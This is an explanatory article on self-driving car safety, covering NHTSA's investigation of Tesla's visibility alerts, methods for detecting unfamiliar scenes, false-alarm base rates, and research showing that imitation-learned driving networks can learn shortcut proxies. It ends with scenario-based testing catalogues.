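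One of the 24 numbered requests that NHTSA sent Tesla in July 2026 concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA considers the document, which is not public, particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Radar would at least provide an independent check, since a strong echo from a stretch of road that the cameras show as empty is a sign that something is wrong.

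Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA let the company postpone eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The postponed answers include the details of each crash and the design of the alerts. Some of the evidence may never become public, because in March Tesla had filed a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covering marked parts of its reply on eight incidents. The investigation still appeared to be open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it.

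### Why a late warning is little use to a driver

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 65 mph on a dry road towards a stopped car that its cameras have not detected. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the alert comes four seconds before the Tesla would hit the stopped car, the Tesla stops with about two metres to spare. If the alert comes two seconds before, the Tesla hits the stopped car at about 58 mph.

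Those figures assume an attentive driver. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and understand the problem would still hit the obstacle at about 40 mph after a four-second warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much time actually passes between fog or dust first appearing, the system detecting it, the alert, and FSD switching off.

How noticeable the alert is also matters. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver who has come to trust the system. The change could still be defensible if the old alert went off so often in harmless conditions that drivers would learn to ignore it.

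Tesla's publicity encourages that trust. The agency listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout. Topka (2025) had already asked the company about its plans to make FSD demand the driver's attention less often. She considered those plans hard to reconcile with a Level 2 system.

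Even a perfect alert about visibility would do little for a driver who was asleep. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure marked with cones and flares on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, although Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

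### Why confidence scores mislead

Tesla's software checks for particular problems such as fog, glare and dust. A more general detector would react to anything far from the training data, including problems that nobody had listed in advance.

The cheapest method uses the confidence score that most classification networks already produce. For each class *i* the network computes a raw score *zᵢ*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

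*pᵢ* = *e*^(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*zⱼ*).

The car raises an alarm if the highest probability falls below some threshold, such as 80%. This works fairly well on familiar inputs, because networks tend to be less confident about the examples they get wrong.

A network's confidence can be badly misleading on unfamiliar inputs, because its probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes it knows. For example, a network with three classes (dry road, puddle and vehicle) and raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 gives dry road a probability of 99.1%. If the car then approaches a sinkhole, all three scores might drop by five, to 1, −4 and −5. There is now much less evidence for every class. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, which haven't changed, so the network is still 99.1% confident that the road is dry.

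Strange inputs can even raise the network's confidence. In the last layer of a typical network, the raw scores are weighted sums of internal features. If an odd scene doubles all the features and the sums have no constant terms, the scores of 6, 1 and 0 become 12, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to about 99.995%.

Engineers can calibrate a network so that it is right on about 90% of the test images to which it assigns 90% confidence. This is useful, but that accuracy is an average over the test images, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a scene unlike any of them.

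### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far a scene lies from the training examples. Comparing raw pixels would be nearly useless, because a small turn of the camera changes almost all of them. Engineers instead use the network's internal features, a list of numbers *f*(*x*) that it computes from the image *x*. If the training examples have an average feature vector *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, the Mahalanobis distance is

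*d*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)].

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature tracks the brightness of the sky and has a standard deviation of 10, while an uncorrelated feature tracks the shape of the road and has a standard deviation of 1. A change of 5 in the sky feature gives a distance of 0.5, which is unremarkable, but the same change in the road feature gives a distance of 5, and the car should treat the scene as unfamiliar.

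Measuring a scene's distance from the known classes avoids the problem with softmax, since a scene can be far from all of them at once. But the distance depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. A network trained to find lanes and vehicles may discard whatever distinguishes brown floodwater from brown tarmac. The two scenes then have nearly the same features, so the distance stays small however deep the water is.

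The measure can also be large for scenes whose unfamiliar features don't affect how the car should drive. A street decorated for a festival may be further from the training data than one with a missing manhole cover, but only the missing cover requires the car to drive differently.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different starting weights, often on different samples of the same recordings. The networks give similar answers in situations that resemble many of the recorded examples. In other situations, their answers may differ because little in training forced them to agree, and engineers can use that disagreement as a warning that conditions are unfamiliar.

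A well-known version for driving comes from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained *K* networks to imitate an expert driver. For a scene *x* and a possible plan *y*, which is a series of future positions *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, network *k* estimates how likely the expert would be to drive that way. It does so one step at a time:

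*qₖ*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *N*(*sₜ*; *μₜ*, *Σₜ*).

Here *N* is a normal distribution, and the network computes its centre *μₜ* and spread *Σₜ* from the scene and the earlier positions in the plan. The disagreement about a plan is the variance of its log-likelihood across the networks:

*u*(*y*) = Varₖ[log *qₖ*(*y* | *x*)].

When *u*(*y*) is high, some networks score the plan as far more typical of the expert than others do, which suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

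Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence that a scene is familiar, because training them on the same recordings gives them the same blind spots. If every recorded drive over a shiny road ended safely, all the networks may learn that shiny roads are safe, and they will agree when the car reaches the edge of a flood. An ensemble of *K* networks also needs roughly *K* times the computing power of one, unless the networks share some of their layers.

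### Planning for the most pessimistic network

Filos and colleagues also used the ensemble to choose what the car does. Their method, robust imitative planning, selects the plan that does best according to whichever network rates it lowest:

*y*\* = argmax over *y* of minₖ log *qₖ*(*y* | *x*).

In practice, the planner also favours plans that end near the destination. Here is an invented example with three plans and three networks, where a number closer to zero means that the expert would be more likely to drive that way:

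| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at speed | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5.0 | −12 |
| Swerve left | −9 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −9 |
| Slow down in lane | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 |

A planner that went by each plan's highest score would keep going, because that plan has the best single score, −1. Averaging the scores favours the swerve, although one network rates it as very unlike the expert. Robust imitative planning goes by each plan's lowest score. It slows down, even though no network rates that plan best, because its lowest score is −5, while those of the other plans are −9 and −12.

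The method works only if at least one network rates the dangerous plan as unlikely for an expert driver. It also measures how typical a plan is of the expert, not how safe it is. If hardly any drivers in the recordings stopped for floods, all the networks may rate stopping as unlikely, and the pessimistic choice could be to drive on.

Filos and colleagues tested their method in CARLA, an open driving simulator. All the systems learned by imitation in one simulated town, then drove on kinds of road the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without breaking a traffic rule or crashing. The first three systems were earlier methods, and the last three used the same kind of ensemble but chose a plan in different ways.

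| System | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning by cheating | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic network | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the ensembles, because they differ only in how they combine the networks' scores. At roundabouts, following the most pessimistic network raised the success rate from 6% to 42%. On hills, averaging the scores worked better.

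Some of the other gains are less certain. On unusual turns, the pessimistic ensemble beat the deep imitative model by about 13 points, but the standard errors were 14 and 11 points. On the same turns, the averaging ensemble committed about 40% more infractions per kilometre than the deep imitative model, though the standard errors were again large. The best system still failed on more than half of its trips through roundabouts, which are a common road feature.

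They also checked whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful signal, but the likelihood from the single deep imitative model was not. Four seconds would be enough for the attentive driver in the earlier example. But the test was built around scenes that led to crashes, so it doesn't show how often the alarm would go off on an ordinary commute.

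In an adaptive version, the car asks an expert what to do whenever *u*(*y*) exceeds a threshold, follows the answer and retrains on it. Success rates rose as the expert gave more demonstrations, although according to the paper, such a system can forget what it learned earlier. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which always answered immediately.

### What newer benchmarks measure

The 2020 experiments used a small simulated town and a few new road shapes. Waymo's research dataset for end-to-end driving, released in 2025, instead contains 4,021 segments recorded in real traffic, showing situations that each make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. A network's score depends on how well its planned path matches the judgement of human raters.

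A high score shows that a network chose well in those rare scenes, which is arguably what matters most, but not that it could detect that the scenes were rare. A system could score well and still assign full confidence to the choices it gets wrong.

Figures from cars on the road would be more useful than either test. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these figures, which would show how often two versions of its visibility software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", raised correct alarms, raised false alarms and missed real problems. The agency also asked how many of the training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. The published correspondence doesn't include any of these figures, so outsiders can't compare Tesla's detector with the research methods.

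### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Let *π* be the share of scenes that are truly unfamiliar, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary scenes in which it raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are correct is

*πt* / [*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Suppose 1 scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of those and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million scenes, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct.

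At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a car that assesses one scene per second would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A driver would soon ignore the alarms, and a robotaxi that pulled over each time would be useless. To make half the alarms correct while still catching as many unfamiliar scenes, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.001%.

A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur in only one pair of scenes in a million. But consecutive scenes are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes a false alarm will probably cause another a second later. Waiting for repeated alarms therefore helps less than that figure suggests.

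The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on the conditions. If a storm makes 1 scene in 50 unfamiliar, about 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A car should therefore respond more strongly to an alarm when a weather warning is in force, and perhaps use a lower threshold. On a clear day, a mild response, such as slowing by 10 mph, makes more sense than an emergency stop.

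NHTSA's questions to Tesla show that this trade-off exists in real products. The agency asked about any changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and about any resulting rise in missed detections. A company that hears complaints only about needless braking has a strong incentive to accept more missed detections, because failing to detect a patch of fog usually doesn't lead to a crash.

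### What a car can do after an alarm

A correct alarm means only that the car's usual judgement may be wrong. The car still has to choose an action, and the safe options often depend on the perception that is now in doubt. To pull over in fog, a car has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty. Knudsen's Waymo in Atlanta tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded car park.

Driverless cars can ask for remote help instead. This works well when requests come one at a time, but a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused many at once. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The company eventually paused its service.

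Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

By that account, the cars had detected the unusual condition and had a suitable rule for it. The problem was that they also asked for confirmation, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was much smaller. These requests cause little disruption when one signal fails, but they obstruct traffic across the city when hundreds fail together.

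Any fixed number of remote assistance staff can answer only so many requests a minute, and waits can grow suddenly once requests exceed that limit. Waymo has about 70 such staff. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure, as are the request rates that follow), they could answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, there would be hardly any wait. At 200 a minute, the queue would grow by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars would be waiting. The last of them would wait more than four minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

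False alarms take up the same staff's time. If 3,000 cars each assess a scene every second and the detector described above sends every alarm to a person, the staff receive about three requests a second. Seventy people would have to answer each request in about 23 seconds to keep up, and nearly all the requests would concern ordinary scenes.

Waymo said after the outage that it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This addresses the cause Waymo described, since hundreds of cars were sending staff much the same request. Staff could confirm once that a district has lost power, and the software could apply that to every signal there. The cars would still have to assess each junction, because a police officer may be directing traffic there.

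The reported mass stop of Baidu's robotaxis in China in 2026 is weaker evidence about whether a car can recognise unfamiliar conditions. To a bystander, cars that have stopped because of a lost connection or a shared software fault look the same as cars waiting for advice. Unless Baidu's cars stopped because of something on the road, the incident is better evidence of how much they depend on shared systems. But the cars need to respond safely whatever made them stop.

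More remote workers would shorten the queue for help but would not prevent wrong answers like the one that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. A remote worker sees the scene through the car's cameras, so if glare or dust obscures the view for the software, the worker may not be able to see either. A power cut can also disrupt the mobile network that carries the request. A car therefore needs a safe action it can take without an answer, such as creeping out of a junction before stopping, and it needs to begin that action while its sensors can still detect the way ahead.

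## Experiments on whether a driving network learned the rule or a proxy

An alarm for unfamiliar conditions doesn't help when a scene looks ordinary but the network has learned the wrong rule for it. This wrong rule, or proxy, leads to the same actions as the intended rule throughout the recordings, so a good test score doesn't reveal it. To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers have to build situations where the two lead to different actions.

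### Why a test score cannot identify the rule

Suppose that all the recordings of water show puddles whose depth the driver could judge. Drivers slowed down more for larger puddles, because those take longer to judge, and then drove through. A network could learn either of two rules from this:

- Slow down as the amount of visible water increases.
- Never enter water whose depth is unknown, and slow down while judging it.

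The two rules produce the same driving on every puddle. The first might be to drive at 40 / (1 + *w*/5) mph, where *w* is the length of the water in metres, which gives 20 mph for a 5-metre puddle and 4 mph for a 45-metre flood. This speed never reaches zero, so a car using the first rule drives slowly into a flood of unknown depth, while a car using the second stops.

Waymo's cars slowed for water on fast roads but failed to stop, so a proxy like this could explain the flood recall. This is a hypothesis, because Waymo has not published the cause.

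The problem is easy to state exactly. If the recordings contain *n* scenes *xᵢ* with the driver's actions *aᵢ*, the average error of a rule *f* is

*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *aᵢ*),

where ℓ measures how far the rule's action is from the driver's. If another rule *g* gives the same action as *f* in every recorded scene, all the terms are equal and *L*(*f*) = *L*(*g*). The same holds for any test set on which the rules agree.

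A test set drawn from the same kind of driving as the training data will usually contain no scenes that distinguish the rule from the proxy. Let *D* be the set of scenes where the two differ, and *P(D)* its share of ordinary driving. The chance that *n* independent test scenes include none from *D* is (1 − *P(D)*)ⁿ. If *P(D)* is one in a million, a test with 100,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of including none. A single scene from *D* would change the score by 0.001 percentage points.

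Which rule a network learns from the recordings may therefore depend partly on chance. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained two identical networks on the same 10 hours of simulated driving and changed only the random seed. In dense traffic in a new town, one network often rear-ended other vehicles, while the other crashed less but tended to stop even when there was no danger.

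### Copying the last action

The driver's previous action can serve as a proxy in almost every recording of driving, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. If a driver changes action 10 times in 1,000 frames, for example from accelerating to braking, a network that always repeats the last action is right on 990 frames, or 99%, but misses all 10 changes.

Overall accuracy can rank a better driver below the copier. Suppose another network gets 9 of the 10 decisions right but is wrong on 2% of the other frames. Its overall accuracy is about 97.9%, lower than the copier's. If engineers instead average the accuracy on the 10 decisions with the accuracy on the other frames, the copier scores 50% and the other network 94%.

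A network can copy its last action if its input contains some trace of it, such as the car's speed or recent path. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) described this danger in an early Waymo experiment. The network learned from about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, which included the car's own positions over the past eight seconds.

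In the recordings, the car soon begins to slow as it approaches a stop sign. The network could match the driver by continuing the slowdown shown in the trail of the car's past positions, without using the sign. When such a network drives by itself, no human has started the braking, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues removed the trail from half of the training examples, so the network had to use other information to predict the driver's actions.

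They then tested the final network in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. This is good evidence that the network responded to the signs, but even with 20 successes out of 20, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The signs were marks on a drawn map, so the test didn't cover recognising a real sign. All five versions the team compared had been trained with the trail partly removed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the removal helped.

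The experiment did show that a score on recordings can be misleading. On 10,000 recorded examples, the basic version predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final one. But in simulation, the basic version hit a parked car in about half of 20 scenarios, compared with 10% for the final version. It also failed to recover in any of the 20 scenarios that started with the car off course. The final version's training included artificially disturbed paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

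### The brake light and the car that would not restart

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the best-known illustration of the problem. Imagine a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to use the road and drives better with less information.

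This is causal confusion, in which an imitating network relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, so the two occur together in the recordings even though the light never makes anyone brake.

Besides proposing the dashboard thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on simple control tasks and video games, with and without a display of the previous action. The networks with the display either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the networks without it or never did. In Pong, the network with the display predicted the expert's moves more accurately on unseen recordings but scored worse when it played.

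For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The two networks had the same design, but only one received the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

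The network with past positions predicted better but drove worse on all three driving measures. Collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference in collisions is uncertain. Past positions also help a driver judge, for example, how fast the car is turning, so engineers can't simply remove every input that could become a proxy.

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar failure in the CARLA simulator and called it the inertia problem. Their networks received a camera image and the car's speed. In a recording made at 10 frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces about 300 frames that pair a speed of zero with no acceleration, and only one that shows the car starting to move. A network can learn not to accelerate whenever the car's speed is zero, so once the car stops, it stays stopped even after the light turns green.

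The researchers trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well, so that it would learn visual signs of when cars move. On empty streets in a new town and new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose only from 13% to 24%, and some cars still failed to restart.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a later method that determines whether the car can move before working out how. This left only a few such failures, some of them at traffic lights. In busier traffic, a stuck car can also start because other vehicles move, but it is then using their movement as another proxy for the green light.

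### High scores without seeing the traffic

Even a network with six cameras can rely mostly on the car's own speed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* In the usual test, a planner predicts where the car should be over the next three seconds, and the score is the distance from where the human driver went. The test is open-loop because the plan never affects what the cameras record next.

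They trained a small network that received no images, only the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and a navigation command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD. They also measured how often each planned path crossed the edge of the road:

| Planner | Average error (metres) | Paths crossing the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 8.62 |
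| Car's own state, no images | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| VAD, cameras and own state | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, cameras and own state | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| VAD, images replaced by blanks | 0.46 | 3.71 |
| VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 | 2.83 |

The network without images had the lowest error. This was possible partly because 73.9% of the data shows cars driving straight ahead, where the current speed and direction predict the car's path over the next three seconds well. The cameras helped keep the planned path on the road, but the standard error measure hardly reflects this.

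The last two rows show that VAD relied much more on its speed input than on its images. Blank images left it unable to detect objects but added only 9 centimetres to its average error, while halving its speed input added almost 3 metres. Any planner should respond to speed, but VAD's plans changed too little when it had no view of the road.

This can make a planner look robust to bad weather. With simulated snow, fog, glare or rain in the images, VAD's average error stayed between 0.44 and 0.45 metres. VAD barely needed the images for this test, so the steady error doesn't show that it copes well with fog.

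Li and colleagues hid inputs in two ways. Blanking the images given to a trained planner tests whether that planner uses them. But a blank image is unfamiliar to the planner, so a bad result could come from that unfamiliarity and not from the missing information. Training a new network without images avoids this problem. It shows whether a planner needs images to do well on the test, but not whether the original planner uses them.

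Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, used the second approach on newer tests designed to be harder to pass with simple cues. They replaced the road view of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored information from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. This memory can show where the lanes and crossings are, but not whether a pedestrian is there now or the light is red.

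On NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real streets, the planner with memory scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for the original with cameras. With neither cameras nor memory, it scored 72.9. The planner makes a single four-second plan, and its input includes the car's speed and acceleration at the start. If the human driver had already begun to brake, the planner could continue braking, especially if its memory contained a crossing ahead.

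The results were very different on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. The test is closed-loop, so the car's actions change what it encounters next, and each route starts from a standstill. The planner with memory completed only 9.5% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 30.5% for the one with cameras. The planner with memory completed all five routes on which another vehicle merges from a ramp, because always slowing down before the merge was enough to complete them.

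Löwens and colleagues ran tests in another simulator, RealEngine, with artificially inserted road users. The planner with memory scored 28.1, less than the 36.3 for holding a constant speed. The version with cameras scored 53.8.

These results show that a planner can score highly on NAVSIM without reacting to current traffic. DrivoR's much better results in the other two tests suggest that it does use its cameras. The team also removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it only there. Its score rose slightly, so it's unlikely that DrivoR had just memorised the test locations.

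### Changing one thing at a time

Closed-loop tests reveal proxies such as the brake light, which stop working once the network drives by itself, but they can miss a proxy that works throughout the simulator. If every simulated construction site has the same warning sign, a car can learn to change lanes for the sign and still complete every route.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether a driving network learned the rule or a proxy, using 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard situation, and the other has the same road, starting points and traffic but one deliberate change. For example, a deer might replace a pedestrian, or a construction site might lose its warning sign. If a car passes the first route and fails the second, the change is the likely reason.

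They tested seven trained driving models, none of which had practised on the altered routes. The last row is a hand-written program with access to the simulator's exact data:

| Model | Success, familiar (%) | Success, altered (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
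| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| Hand-written program | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

*BLUE* (2026) defines the relative change as 100 × (*M*_altered − *M*_familiar) / *M*_familiar. The average drop for the trained models was 22.8% by this measure, or about 15 percentage points. The team had extended the hand-written program to handle the altered routes, so the program's good results show that the routes are passable but are not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better.

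The average also combines very different results for different types of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four strongest models using a score out of 100 that combines success with driving quality. The score fell by only about 7% when the models needed a familiar response, such as braking, to something that looked different, but by about 54% when they needed unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

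PlanT 2.0 provides the clearest example of a proxy. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its mistakes. When the team removed the traffic cones from construction routes but left the large construction warning blocking the lane, PlanT no longer avoided the warning, and its score fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved for a mailbox on the centre line that didn't block its path, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might. These results strongly suggest that PlanT had learned to respond to the cones rather than to the blocked lane.

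PlanT is a research model trained in a simulator, so its results aren't evidence about why Waymo's cars drove between cones. The 100 pairs of routes also cover 17 kinds of change, so the result for each kind depends on only about six pairs.

A lower score can also have a less obvious cause. When the team covered parts of stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It had recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

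Changing one thing at a time can also miss a proxy. Suppose a network changes lanes if it detects either cones or a warning sign. Removing either one alone has no effect, so the network appears to recognise the blocked lane itself. It fails only when both are missing. With ten possible cues, there are 1,024 combinations to test.

The same method could separate the two water rules. Engineers would keep the size of the pool fixed and hide whatever reveals its depth, such as a kerb. A car that relies on size would drive through as before, and one that relies on depth cues would stop. But the water in the altered scene has to look and behave like real water, which is why generated video has become an attractive way to make such scenes.

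### Stated reasons and internal signals

Some driving networks, such as SimLingo, can describe the scene or explain their actions in words, but this text can be wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence of the rule they follow. On one kind of altered route, where a group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its text often described following a car or cyclist that didn't exist.

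In one example, SimLingo planned to slow down, as it would behind a slow vehicle, and its explanation matched that plan. But both seem to have come from the familiar situation of following a vehicle, which didn't prepare the car for pedestrians who suddenly stop. A match between explanation and action is therefore weak evidence that either is based on the actual scene.

Researchers can test this more directly by asking a model driving questions without showing it the scene. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clear images, damaged images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers without the image and scored about as well as they did with it. They could recognise problems such as fog or a failed camera to some extent, but mentioned them only when asked directly.

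The questions were part of the problem. In the dataset the team started from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, so a model that always gave that answer would score higher than one that examined the image and was right 75% of the time. The team rebalanced the answers for their own test. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may use images better. The method remains useful for any model that explains its driving, because a good explanation should change, or at least become less certain, when the image is removed.

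A model that answers questions about images well may not drive well. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) therefore tests both skills, with questions about driving scenes and 100 closed-loop scenarios in which the model controls the car.

Engineers can also examine what happens inside a network. TransFuser++ displays the objects it detects. On one blocked road, it correctly marked a vehicle in its path but planned to drive at full speed. On other routes, it marked nothing where its lidar data clearly showed an obstacle. The network failed to respond to the obstacle in the first case and failed to recognize it in the second, though a bystander would see a car hit an obstacle in both.

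Where a network has no such display, researchers can train a probe, a small separate model that uses the network's internal numbers *h* to predict, for example, whether there is water ahead. They train it on *h* recorded from many scenes. If the probe predicts correctly on new scenes, *h* contains information about water. But the network may not use that information, just as TransFuser++ detected the vehicle and drove on.

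To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can remove it. If the probe finds that water corresponds to a direction *u* of length 1 among the internal numbers, they replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

and check whether the plan changes. A change shows that the network used something along that direction. It might have been water, or it might have been dark patches on the road, which occur in many of the same images. No change is also inconclusive, because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

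Li and colleagues built two versions of their own camera-based planner, one with the car's speed and other state data and one without, and mapped where each version's internal features were most active. In the version without those data, the activity was mostly ahead of the car, where a driver would look, but in the version with them it was mostly close around the car and often behind it. This fits the other evidence that the planner relied little on the images, though an activity map alone wouldn't have proved it.

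### Why more data may not help

Recording more ordinary driving adds more situations in which the rule and the proxy agree. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and got most of their best results with 10. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car wouldn't restart. The extra hours came from one small simulated town, so they added many more waiting cars and little variety. Real fleets collect far more varied data, so the effect may be weaker or absent for them.

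Rare examples also have little influence on training unless engineers give them extra weight. A network can reduce its total training error more by steering slightly better on ordinary roads than by getting the few recorded floods right.

Practice in a simulator exposes proxies such as braking only when the brake light is on, because a car that relies on them soon crashes. But if every simulated puddle is shallow, practice won't expose the proxy of slowing down and driving through every puddle.

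De Haan and colleagues proposed a more targeted approach. They treated each part of the input as either a possible cause of the expert's action or irrelevant, and trained one network that could drive under any combination of these choices. Then they either let the network drive under different combinations and compared the results, or asked an expert about the scenes where its actions differed most between combinations. They reported that this needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the network encounters while driving. Their tests had relatively few input features, though, and 30 features give more than a billion combinations.

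Asking an expert about cases where the rules that fit the recordings disagree makes good use of the expert's time, because each answer eliminates some of those rules. For water, a few examples of drivers turning back at floods would help more than thousands of extra puddles. But if all the floods are brown, the network could still learn a proxy, because "stop for brown water" fits the examples as well as "stop for water of unknown depth". Engineers would need a shallow brown puddle or a deep pool that reflects a blue sky to tell the two rules apart.

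## Testing by catalogued scenarios

The altered routes in *Fail2Drive* are a small catalogue of test situations. Companies that build driving systems keep much larger catalogues and test new software on them, usually in a simulator. This lets engineers test the software every night on situations such as a flooded underpass, which a car may drive for years without encountering.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) argues that proving the safety of a highly automated car by distance driven alone would cost too much, and proposes deliberately varying the situations instead. Its way of describing scenarios became part of PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. The project's 17 partners worked on a "highway chauffeur", which PEGASUS (2018) defined as a system that follows traffic and changes lanes on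 motorways at up to 130 km/h. Successors such as VV-Methods, which ended in 2023, moved on to city streets.

### A flooded underpass at three levels

Safety experts discuss a situation in words, but a simulator needs exact numbers. Menzel and colleagues therefore describe each scenario at three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario describes the situation in words.
- A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range of values.
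- A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that anyone can repeat the test.

For a flooded underpass, the functional scenario might read: "A car approaches an underpass where water covers the lane. Another car follows it, and cars ahead may have driven through." The other two levels could look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest water depth | 0–90 cm | 40 cm |
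| Length of the water | 5–50 m | 20 m |
| Approach speed | 5–50 mph | 40 mph |
| Light | 1–100,000 lux | 10 lux (street lamps) |
| Gap to the car behind | 0.5–5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Cars ahead that got through | 0–9 | 2 |

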